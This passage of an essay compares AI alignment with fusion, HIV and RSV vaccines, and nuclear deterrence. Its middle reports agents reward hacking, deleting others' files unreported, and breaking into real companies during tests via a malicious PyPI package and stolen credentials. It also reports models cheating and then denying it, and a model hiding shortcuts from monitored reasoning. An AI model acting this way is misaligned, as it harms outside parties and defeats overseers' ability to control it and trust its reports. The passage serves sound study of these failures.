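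His example of such an idea comes from the history of neural networks. A network passes numbers through many layers, and each layer applies a simple function to them. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. To train a network, software sends a correction signal backwards through the layers, multiplying it at each layer by the slope of the function. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than a quarter. After ten layers that multiplication alone can shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its original size, so the early layers learn almost nothing.

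The sigmoid's replacement, ReLU, is max(*x*, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope for positive numbers is 1, so the signal passes through without shrinking. Any programmer could have written it in 1990 without a bigger budget or a better factory. Yudkowsky fears that today's alignment methods are like sigmoids, and that nobody will find the equivalent of ReLU in time.

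In fact, the researcher Kunihiko Fukushima used the same function in work on artificial vision in 1969. It caught on only around 2010, partly through a paper that Hinton co-wrote, when computers were becoming fast enough to train deep networks and show how useful it was. The idea had been in print for about 40 years, but researchers had no way to recognise that it mattered. An idea from the future textbook might likewise already be in the alignment literature, unrecognised.

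Nobody can check Yudkowsky's six-month figure, and he offers no proof that the textbook could exist. The Sun proves that nuclear fusion works, but there is no comparable example of people reliably directing a mind far more capable than their own. His concession still has value, because his case for alarm would be simpler without it.

If Yudkowsky is right, alignment is also unusual in lacking almost nothing except ideas. By contrast, a textbook on fusion power from 2126 would save physicists many years of experiments, but they would still have to build the factories, train the welders and pour the concrete.

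### Fusion power, level by level

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, which releases energy. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how the Sun does it, and the United States set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952. If a technology counts as available once it is possible in principle, fusion has been available for most of a century.

Fusion first produced more energy than was delivered to the target, at small scale, on 5 December 2022. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fired its lasers at a capsule of fuel and got 1.5 times as much energy from the fusion as the lasers had delivered (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). On 7 April 2025 it got 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, according to the facility's operator, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). The output was roughly what an electric oven uses in an hour. These figures count only the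 energy that reaches the target, and the lasers draw hundreds of megajoules from the grid to deliver it. As of August 2026, no other machine had produced more fusion energy than it took to heat the fuel (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*).

Nobody has fusion power at full scale. Scientific American's *Could fusion energy soon join the U.S. power grid?* reported that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the American company Shankland works for, applied in April 2026 to connect a future power station to the grid. The article added that physicists had yet to prove that fusion could supply power on a large scale. The company hopes to demonstrate its test machine, SPARC, in 2027 and open the power station in the early 2030s.

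Even a reactor that produced plenty of surplus energy would need fuel and durable walls. The most practical fuel includes tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that barely exists in nature, so each plant would have to breed its own. The reaction also releases fast neutrons that damage the machine around it. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says in Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* that companies have yet to seriously address burdens such as breeding tritium. In June 2026 another company, Realta Fusion, announced that its machine had lit a string of bulbs. Lobner (2026), in *First generation of electric power from a fusion machine reported*, compares this with a similar milestone at an early nuclear reactor. But a machine can light bulbs while consuming far more electricity than it produces.

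So one person can truthfully say that fusion has been possible for 90 years, another that it has worked for four years, and a third that it doesn't work yet. Whether AI is unique also depends on what counts as a solution. If a solution only has to be possible in principle, AI is not unique, because even Yudkowsky grants that alignment is possible in principle. If a solution must have worked against an opponent or in a real emergency, AI may still not be unique, because it is doubtful that every other danger has such a solution. AI is most likely to be unique under a standard somewhere between these two.

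A fair comparison judges both dangers at the same level. Someone who calls climate change solved because fusion is possible, and alignment unsolved because nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, is holding AI to a much higher standard. Hinton is consistent because he asks of both dangers whether anybody knows what to do.

### Does anyone know the way?

Hinton's question suggests a better defence of the contrast than any single level does. On this view, fusion researchers know which approach to pursue and need only time and money to make it work, whereas alignment researchers don't agree on an approach.

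Fusion does have a clear measure of progress, which alignment lacks. Whether a fuel releases more energy than it absorbs depends mainly on its density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. The product of these three values is called the triple product, and Wurzel and Hsu plot its record value against the date for competing types of machine. An investor with no interest in plasma physics can see from the chart whether the field is making progress.

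The triple product can be misleading, but physicists know when it is. An experiment called MagLIF achieved a triple product that would be about enough to break even in a typical magnetic machine. But its fuel was roughly an eighth as hot as that calculation assumes, so it was far from breaking even. Wurzel and Hsu can explain the discrepancy with a theory that connects what physicists measure to the energy they want to produce. In that theory, density and holding time can make up for each other, but temperature has to be right separately.

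Fusion experts don't agree on the path to a working power plant. Helion has promised Microsoft electricity from fusion by 2029, though it missed an earlier projection of net electricity by 2024. It fires two rings of plasma at each other and compresses them. John Slough, whose research gave rise to the company, now says that doing this so violently will make the plasma unstable and ruin its confinement. Helion's chief executive replies that Slough's models are dated and that the pulses are too short for many instabilities to grow. The company treats fusion mainly as a manufacturing problem, while Slough thinks the physics won't allow its approach. Scientific American notes that Helion publishes very little peer-reviewed data on its plasma's performance, so outsiders can't easily judge, though both sides know which measurements would settle the argument.

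HIV vaccine researchers have had a harder time. In 1984 Margaret Heckler, the American health secretary, predicted a vaccine within two years, according to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*. *Major Scientific Hurdles in HIV Vaccine Development* describes the expectation at the time more modestly, as a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Tests began within a few years, but the vaccines didn't work.

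Most vaccines against viruses recreate the immunity that people acquire by recovering from an infection. *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?* explains that the natural response to HIV doesn't stop a person from catching the virus again, so researchers had no suitable response to copy. Building more factories would not have solved this problem.

HIV vaccine researchers could also measure immune responses, but a stronger response did not mean better protection. A trial in Thailand, reported in 2009, found that a vaccine reduced infections by 31 per cent. Researchers then tried almost the same vaccine in South Africa with a different adjuvant, an ingredient that boosts the immune response. It produced a stronger overall response than the Thai version but gave no protection. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026)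 reports that this was likely because the gentler Thai adjuvant had steered the response towards one particular part of the virus. In *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time*, de Miguel writes that no HIV vaccine has yet shown protection in large trials, which is fair if the modest Thai result is excluded because nobody managed to repeat it.

A more promising route is to copy the few people with HIV who produce broadly neutralising antibodies, which can block many strains of the virus. Researchers are trying to train other people's immune systems to make these antibodies through a planned series of injections. *Two HIV vaccine trials show proof of concept* (2025), from the non-profit vaccine developer IAVI, reports that the first step works in people, based on two small trials. In mid-2026 the full series produced such antibodies in the blood of about 44 per cent of the monkeys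 that received it, but the researchers didn't test whether the antibodies prevent infection, and they are still planning a trial of the whole series in people (McCurry-Schmidt, in *New HIV vaccine shows unprecedented success in preclinical study*). An HIV vaccine therefore works at small scale if the aim is to produce the antibodies, but not yet if the aim is to stop people catching HIV.

Alignment looks more like the HIV vaccine than like fusion. Developers can measure how often a model lies or breaks its rules, and newer models often do better. But, as Pachocki wrote, they lack a theory of how good behaviour will carry over to new circumstances. Without one, a better score may not mean that a model will behave well in those circumstances, just as a stronger immune response did not protect people from HIV in the South African trial.

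This only partly supports the contrast between AI and other risks. It does distinguish alignment from fusion, but HIV researchers also spent decades without a path, so the problem isn't unique to AI. Defenders of the contrast still have to show that no other catastrophic risk shares this problem. An engineered virus that defeated the usual method of making vaccines would share it.

### Missing ideas and missing development

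In 1941, penicillin still needed development, meaning the work of building, testing and producing something people already understand. Other solutions still need an idea, because they depend on something nobody yet understands. Historians can usually tell afterwards which was missing, but experts judging beforehand have mistaken each for the other.

Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) causes severe lung infections in babies and old people. In 1966 researchers made a vaccine by killing the virus with formalin, as Jonas Salk had done for polio a decade earlier. The work must have looked routine. But vaccinated children who later caught RSV became sicker than they would have without the vaccine, and two died. The cause was not evident for 50 years, according to *Recent advances in the prevention and treatment of respiratory syncytial virus disease*.

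The explanation involves a protein on the virus's surface that changes shape when the virus enters a cell. The most effective antibodies attack the protein's earlier shape. Killikelly, Kanekiyo and Graham (2016), in *Pre-fusion F is absent on the surface of formalin-inactivated respiratory syncytial virus*, found that the vaccine from the 1960s displayed mainly the later shape. Vaccinated children had therefore made many antibodies that bound to the virus without disabling it. People had assumed that formalin would kill the virus without otherwise changing it much.

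Researchers developed effective vaccines after they worked out the protein's structure and learned to hold it in its earlier shape. American regulators approved two of them for older adults in May 2023, according to *Efficacy, immunogenicity and safety of respiratory syncytial virus prefusion F vaccine*. In 1966 a government with unlimited political will could have ordered mass production of the formalin vaccine, but that vaccine would have done great harm.

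NIF is a case of the opposite error. It missed its target of achieving ignition by 2012, and in 2016 a US government review questioned whether it would ever get there in its existing form. Critics had good grounds to suspect that something in the physics was wrong. Six years later it achieved ignition with essentially the same laser, modestly upgraded, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the improvement in the 2025 record to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. Some of the new target designs could be called ideas, but they refined a method that physicists already understood and didn't require a discovery like the shape of the RSV protein.

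One clue that a solution only needs more development is that experts can name the missing part and say how good it has to be. The fusion machine SPARC is a typical example. When physicists reviewed the early plans, their only worry was whether anyone could build the magnets, according to the company's chief scientist. The company tested a large prototype in 2021 and had tested 13 of the production magnets by August 2026. This proves little about fusion, because Shankland's account appears on the company's own blog and the machine hadn't yet run.

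Another clue is whether people can explain their failures. After 1966, RSV researchers could not, a sign that they had misunderstood something basic. But this clue is available only after a failure. Before the trial, the formalin vaccine would have passed any reasonable check, because nobody thought to question the mistaken assumption behind it.

For systems that people can still monitor, the 40 things on Shlegeris's list are mostly development work. For superintelligence, the missing piece Pachocki names is a theory, and nobody can say how good it has to be or order one from a supplier, so the better guess is that an idea is missing. If that guess is wrong, researchers may waste years looking for an insight they don't need. But if they wrongly assume that only development remains, they would be repeating the error of 1966, which vaccine researchers had another 57 years to correct.

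## How much of the alignment problem is solved in 2026

Most people who use a chatbot for a week find that it does roughly what they ask, refuses a few dangerous requests and stays polite. This would be hard to explain if nobody had solved any part of alignment. The claim that AI risk has no known technical solution therefore needs checking against existing models, and then against the superintelligent ones people fear.

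### Why most models behave well most of the time

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which lets it imitate almost any writer, helpful or not. They then train it on examples of good answers. Next, people, or other models following written principles, pick the better of two answers from the network, and software adjusts it to produce more answers like the ones picked. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and is adjusted to produce more like those that score well. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests.

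This works in ordinary use because most requests resemble something in the training material, and companies keep correcting behavior that annoys customers. Companies also put filters around the model to block some dangerous requests, so the model's own behavior accounts for only part of the success.

The score is the weak point because it only stands in for what the developer wants, and a model can learn to raise it in ways the developer would object to. Researchers call this reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) assigned to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

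In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a test of how often AI models cheat. It put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeated every variant five times. The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. A gap that wide suggests that some developers know how to prevent much of the cheating and that others haven't caught up or haven't tried hard enough.

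Earlier results were worse. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most denied it when asked. The tasks were different from Gray Swan's, so the two results don't establish a trend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, concluded that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but found mixed evidence on whether they cheat more often.

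OpenAI's own figures also point to progress. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through 54,000 simulated tasks of the kind its staff give to models, and counted about half as many serious signs of misalignment as with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warns that the model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. It may therefore behave better in tests than in real use, which limits what these results show.

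### Four break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the computers of three real organisations during security tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and reported finding no others as serious after scanning about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did).

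Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine in a made-up scenario and retrieve a secret. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic ran the models without the anti-hacking safeguards it builds into its products.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that the exercise covered it, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake, but usually carried on when researchers replayed the episode. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside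 systems when it could not abort its task.

Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. About 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, it reached the real internet. It then published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. To register an account it needed an email address, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them, but one machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

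In July Anthropic said the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but it later retracted that explanation after experimenting on Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written in its reasoning that the systems were real for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

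The researchers also replayed the transcript from just before the model committed itself to the malicious package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. Stating outright that the machine was a live host on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by that route. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of the model's own turns came after it.

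Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were reckless in pursuing their task. It found no attempt to hide their actions and no sign of goals beyond the exercise. The incidents are therefore poor evidence for the fear that today's models secretly have other goals. They fit better with the danger Pachocki describes, that hard training on difficult tasks can teach a model to bend its principles to complete them. But Anthropic looked for a single cause in its training and didn't find one. The biased reasoning appeared in training runs but didn't become more common as training went on, so the training tasks probably didn't reward it directly.

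In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how concerning the 30 per cent rate is. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning.

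Anthropic acknowledges that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but isolation can't be the whole answer, because companies want to connect agents to the internet and much useful work requires it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had connected it deliberately. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its testing, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They included attempts to create fake online identities.

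Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, which is more worrying than the break-ins. The company had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has now added one, which is ordinary development work. But Anthropic says that designing tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

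### A model that failed its tests

Sometimes the tests catch a problem. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model able to do more complex tasks with less human help, in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed in late September that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) adds that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of company standards. According to Reuters' summary of the Journal's story, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks.

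GPT-6.2 Astra, the version that came first in Gray Swan's test, followed in November. OpenAI can evidently recognise some badly aligned models and train a better one, but it apparently can't assume that a fairly well-behaved model will still behave as well after a small update. Aircraft makers also find faults in testing, but they can usually calculate beforehand whether a modified wing will hold.

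### Hidden shortcuts

In October 2026 Google reported what happened when it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning, which developers read to catch bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run that was not part of any model Google released. During training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, so a person reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took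 without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If these features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end.

In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which helps rule out other explanations. This was one small experiment, but it supports the worry that such training teaches a model to hide what it does.

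Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model stays within restrictions more often than its predecessor but has more control over what appears in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. Cheng points out that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro had even more of this control than current models, but nobody knew this at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet. At Anthropic, a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The company's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

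### Reading a model from the inside

Because a model's words may mislead, interpretability researchers study its activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it runs. They have tried for years to work out what these numbers represent. A complete explanation could reveal whether a model is aligned or only appears to be.

Anthropic used two such tools on the break-ins. The natural language autoencoder learns to describe a set of activations in a paragraph of plain English from which the activations can be rebuilt. The template lens measures how closely a set of activations resembles the average set that comes just before a given word. When both tools indicated the same idea, the researchers took that as meaningful evidence that the idea was present in the network.

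The tools gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 sometimes sounded more certain that it was in a simulation than its activations indicated, which its words alone could not have revealed. But the autoencoder can produce false output, and the lens only scores single words. Although the Mythos 5 finding casts doubt on the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, Anthropic says it trusts these more than the tools because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

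In December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team would move away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but translating activations into text was working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors with it and run them on its products. Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

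A monitor that catches many bad actions is useful for present models even if it misses some, but it is much less useful against a superintelligence that could do irreversible harm the one time the monitor fails. A complete explanation would have been more valuable in that case, but the people best placed to find one have decided to work on other things for now.

### Can AI do the missing research?

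OpenAI's hope that AI will help to solve alignment depends on whether AI can do research. In November 2026 the testing organisation METR published evaluations of public models, testing the abilities that would let them speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

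In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but had not significantly sped up the process as a whole. Automating some steps may not save much time, because the project still has to wait for the others. If solving alignment requires a new idea, speeding up the routine steps may not produce it.

AI already does much of the tedious work of alignment research. To look for more break-ins, Anthropic used software to pick out 9.2 million suspicious transcripts and Claude to review them, which no human team could have done in the time available. It also used models to grade most of its experiments, and admits that it could not check every grade by hand.

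Checking proposed solutions to alignment seems to be a harder problem than a shortage of ideas. People can run a program written by an AI to see whether it works, but an AI's claim to have found a way of aligning superintelligence would be far harder to check. Most of the models that cheated in the UK institute's tests denied it when asked, and an AI that misreports its own work would be a poor choice for research that people can't verify. Rapid improvement on tests is reasonable evidence that AI could speed up the parts of alignment research with measurable results, but little evidence that it could speed up the rest.

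### Present models and superintelligence

Nearly all this evidence concerns models that people can still supervise, at least with effort. Anthropic's researchers could read what Mythos 5 did, replay it and work out where it went wrong. Google could tell that its model was cheating silently because the cheating was visible in its solutions. People might not be able to follow a superintelligence's solutions either, and they might have no chance to investigate afterwards.

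The failures support the modest claim that nobody can yet show that present methods would carry over to a superintelligence, not the stronger claim that aligning one is impossible. Falling rates of cheating don't show that this work is under way. Developers still find serious faults after release in systems they can inspect as often as they like, and it would be odd to expect fewer surprises from one they understand less well. Optimists can fairly answer that developers learned a lot from those faults and that the next models were better, but this has worked so far because the faults were survivable.

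On the four levels of solution, alignment of present models is well past small-scale demonstrations. It works at full scale for ordinary conversation, at a cost companies willingly pay. For agents that work alone for hours, it reaches that level only partly, since the best models rarely cheat in tests but others cheat more often than not. Alignment has not reached the last level, which is to work against an opponent or in a real emergency. OpenAI has made GPT-6 Astra more resistant to users who try to trick it into breaking its rules, but the company claims only an improvement over earlier models. When Claude models faced a situation nobody had planned for, several attacked real organisations.

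Alignment of superintelligence is on the first level, possible in principle, but only in the weak sense that no known law of nature rules it out. It is not solved in principle, because researchers don't agree on even the outline of a solution. Today's well-behaved models don't put it on the second level as small-scale demonstrations, because a prototype counts on NASA's scale only if it deals with the critical problems of scaling up. The critical problem here is keeping a system reliable when people can no longer judge its work, and nobody has a superintelligence to test solutions on.

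## Nuclear deterrence as a danger that technology cannot remove

Hardin took the phrase "no technical solution" from an article about the danger of nuclear war. Governments keep their nuclear warheads largely because they fear other governments. Technicians know how to dismantle the warheads, which makes nuclear war look like the clearest case of a danger that governments could end whenever they chose, but dismantling every warhead would not remove that fear.

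### How deterrence works

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat works only if the threatening side would still have usable weapons after its enemy's heaviest possible surprise attack. Strategists call weapons that would survive such an attack a secure second-strike force. If both sides have one, neither can gain by attacking, because the victim would destroy the attacker's cities in return.

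*National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Wiesner and York, 1964) lists three practical ways to help missiles survive an attack. A government can harden them, for example by putting them in concrete silos. It can conceal them or keep them moving, for example on submarines. Or it can build more of them than the enemy can hit, which Wiesner and York considered the surest method. The enemy also has to know that enough missiles would survive, or the threat of retaliation won't deter it.

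If one side's missiles are few and exposed, an enemy could destroy them by striking first. In a crisis, their owner therefore has a reason to launch them before they are lost. The enemy knows this, so it has a reason to strike even sooner. Both sides would have little time to think, because a missile travels between continents in about 30 minutes, compared with 20 hours for a 1940s bomber.

Steps that protect one side can look to the other like preparations for attack. Wiesner and York's example was a programme to build shelters for civilians. Soviet planners would have had to read an American programme as a sign that a first strike was coming, because a government that meant to attack would want to shelter its people before the retaliation arrived. Wiesner and York wrote that the Americans would have been remiss not to read a Soviet programme the same way.

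Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape the theory of deterrence, recalls a related difficulty in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009). Strategists wanted any emergency preparations to be invisible, so as not to alarm the enemy, but also visible enough that the enemy could see when nobody was making them.

### A crisis in numbers

The table uses invented figures for a crisis between two states, A and B, that both have vulnerable missiles. Peace is worth 0, and being struck first is worth -100. Each cell lists A's result first.

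| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, −20 |
| A strikes | −20, −100 | −80, −80 |

If A were certain that B would wait, A would wait too, because 0 is better than −20. If A were certain that B would strike, A would do better to strike too, because −80 is better than −100. Neither side wants a war, and each would start one only if it feared that the other was about to.

Suppose A thinks B will strike with probability *p*. Waiting gives A an average result of −100*p*, while striking gives −20(1 − *p*) − 80*p*, or −20 − 60*p*. Striking is therefore better for A once *p* is more than a half. B makes the same calculation, so anything that frightens B should also raise A's estimate of *p*.

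If both sides have secure second-strike forces, A loses 90 by striking while B waits, because B will still retaliate, and each side loses 95 if both strike. By the same reasoning, A should strike only if it is about 95 per cent sure that B will. Secure forces therefore give frightened leaders much less reason to start a war, though they don't make war any less destructive. Engineers have also reduced the risk of accidents and misunderstandings with coded locks on warheads, hotlines between capitals and explosives that are hard to set off by mistake.

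Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow predicted that without drastic cuts in nuclear arms, thermonuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty". In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that nobody seemed to find this extravagant, and he left open whether avoiding nuclear war was an achievement or "stunning good fortune".

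Eighty years without a nuclear war is too short a record to show whether deterrence is safe. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the world would still have about a 45 per cent chance of getting through 80 years without one, yet a war would be more likely than not over the next century.

Deterrence may not be the only thing that has restrained nuclear states. Schelling also credits a taboo, a widespread feeling that using nuclear weapons is abhorrent, which he thinks has held these states back even in wars against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. The taboo is a change in values, so it is not a technical solution by Hardin's definition.

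### Wiesner and York's argument

Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and York had been chief scientist at the Pentagon. In their article, they argued for stopping nuclear tests. It appeared in *Scientific American* a month before the 1964 presidential election, when Wiesner was a leading member of a group of scientists backing Lyndon Johnson. They were not neutral, but they based the article on technical reasoning and thought a Soviet weapons expert could have written almost the same one.

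Wiesner and York began with how many Americans the Soviet Union could kill if it decided to attack and accept the retaliation. In the early 1950s, with bombers carrying fission bombs, it could have killed or injured millions. By the late 1950s, with better bombers and thermonuclear bombs, the number was in the tens of millions. By 1964, with missiles as well, it was around 100 million. American military power had grown throughout that period, and they did not think anyone in Washington had been negligent. Soviet engineers had made good use of modern science too. The Soviet Union's position was similar but much worse.

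Wiesner and York thought better technology could not have reversed the trend, because the attacker had gained too large an advantage. In the Battle of Britain, the defenders won by shooting down about one bomber in ten on each raid, so a bomber and its crew delivered only about ten loads before they were lost. A missile force might have ten thermonuclear warheads for every important target, so the attack succeeds even if the defence stops 90 per cent of them.

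Shelters would not have saved the defenders. Wiesner and York expected people in cities to realise that fallout shelters were useless against blast, and to demand stronger ones. People would then find they could not reach the stronger shelters in time, and would end up having to live and work underground. Even interceptors that worked perfectly would be dangerous if only one side had them, because the other side could no longer retaliate and might fear an attack at any moment.

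Both countries therefore grew steadily stronger militarily but steadily less secure. The scientists' "considered professional judgment" was that this dilemma had no technical solution, and that governments would make matters worse if they looked for one only in science and technology.

This was a judgement, not a proof, and it depended on measuring security by the harm an enemy could do, without asking how likely the enemy was to do it. A supporter of deterrence could reply that Americans were safer in 1964 than in 1954 if the prospect of 100 million casualties on each side had made war much less likely. Their forecast of a "steady open spiral downward into oblivion" has not come true so far. But the part of their argument that matters here has held up well, because more than 60 years later no country can protect its people from a large nuclear attack.

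### Better aim and better sensors

Technology has also begun to weaken some of the methods that Wiesner and York listed for protecting missiles. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. The chance rose mainly because submarines could fix their own position more precisely and missiles had better guidance.

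This change greatly reduces the number of warheads an attacker needs. If each warhead independently has a chance *q* of destroying a silo, *N* warheads have a combined chance of 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying one silo, the attacker would have needed 49 warheads in 1985, but needs two with the newer figure. For a field of 200 silos, the total falls from 9,800 warheads to 400.

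Hiding weapons is also becoming harder. In the Gulf War of 1991, American forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. They now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send the data to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be dangerous, because they would leave an attacker with fewer targets to hit while its conventional weapons and sensors keep improving.

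Critics replied in letters to the journal *Physics and Society* in 2018. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accepted the point about silos but thought it mattered little, since only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos. That is less true now that China has built three large silo fields, which already held more than 100 missiles according to a 2025 American assessment reported by SIPRI. Carr and MacDonald also complained that Lieber and Press had listed improvements in finding weapons without comparing them with improvements in hiding weapons.

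In the same exchange, Alvin Saperstein of Wayne State University argued that, under the known laws of physics, none of the new technology would prevent submarines from retaliating. Lieber and Press answered that during some periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that this doesn't show that anyone could do the same to American submarines. Lieber and Press had not estimated the crucial quantity, which is the greatest distance at which an enemy could hear an American submarine.

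The critics have the stronger argument about American submarines, because Lieber and Press infer a future danger from a general trend and from the history of a different navy. Lieber and Press make a stronger case about poorer states with small arsenals, and they accept that rich states can still keep their forces safe. The outcome is unclear for mobile missiles on land. Green and Long think that radar satellites could help the United States find Chinese launchers, but they say it is hard to predict which country would win a long contest between hiding launchers and finding them.

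A nuclear force may deter an enemy even if the enemy could destroy most of it. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by the Japanese defence institute NIDS, attributes this argument to optimists. In the example of 200 silos, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one should still expect about two to survive, and their missiles could destroy at least two cities. Few leaders would choose to risk that, though one who expected to be attacked anyway might. Either way, engineers can't make a force permanently secure, because the other side's engineers keep working on ways to destroy it.

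### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement, and Donald Trump turned the offer down. The American government wanted a new kind of agreement that included China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that no negotiations had begun with Russia or China by December.

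On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but they set out no steps to limit their arsenals. That morning Trump had told Fox News that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). He also said that China would stop building more if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, and that giving them up was "a hard thing" for him to do.

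Meanwhile the number of usable warheads is rising. SIPRI put it at 9,745 in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that this was the ninth annual increase in a row. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. It is also putting some of them on missiles in peacetime and building an early-warning system, which SIPRI thinks is an attempt to make its second-strike force more secure. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that advocates of a larger US arsenal cite China's deployments as a reason to load more warheads onto American missiles, a reaction that fits the arms race Wiesner and York described.

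### A technical dead end with a political way out

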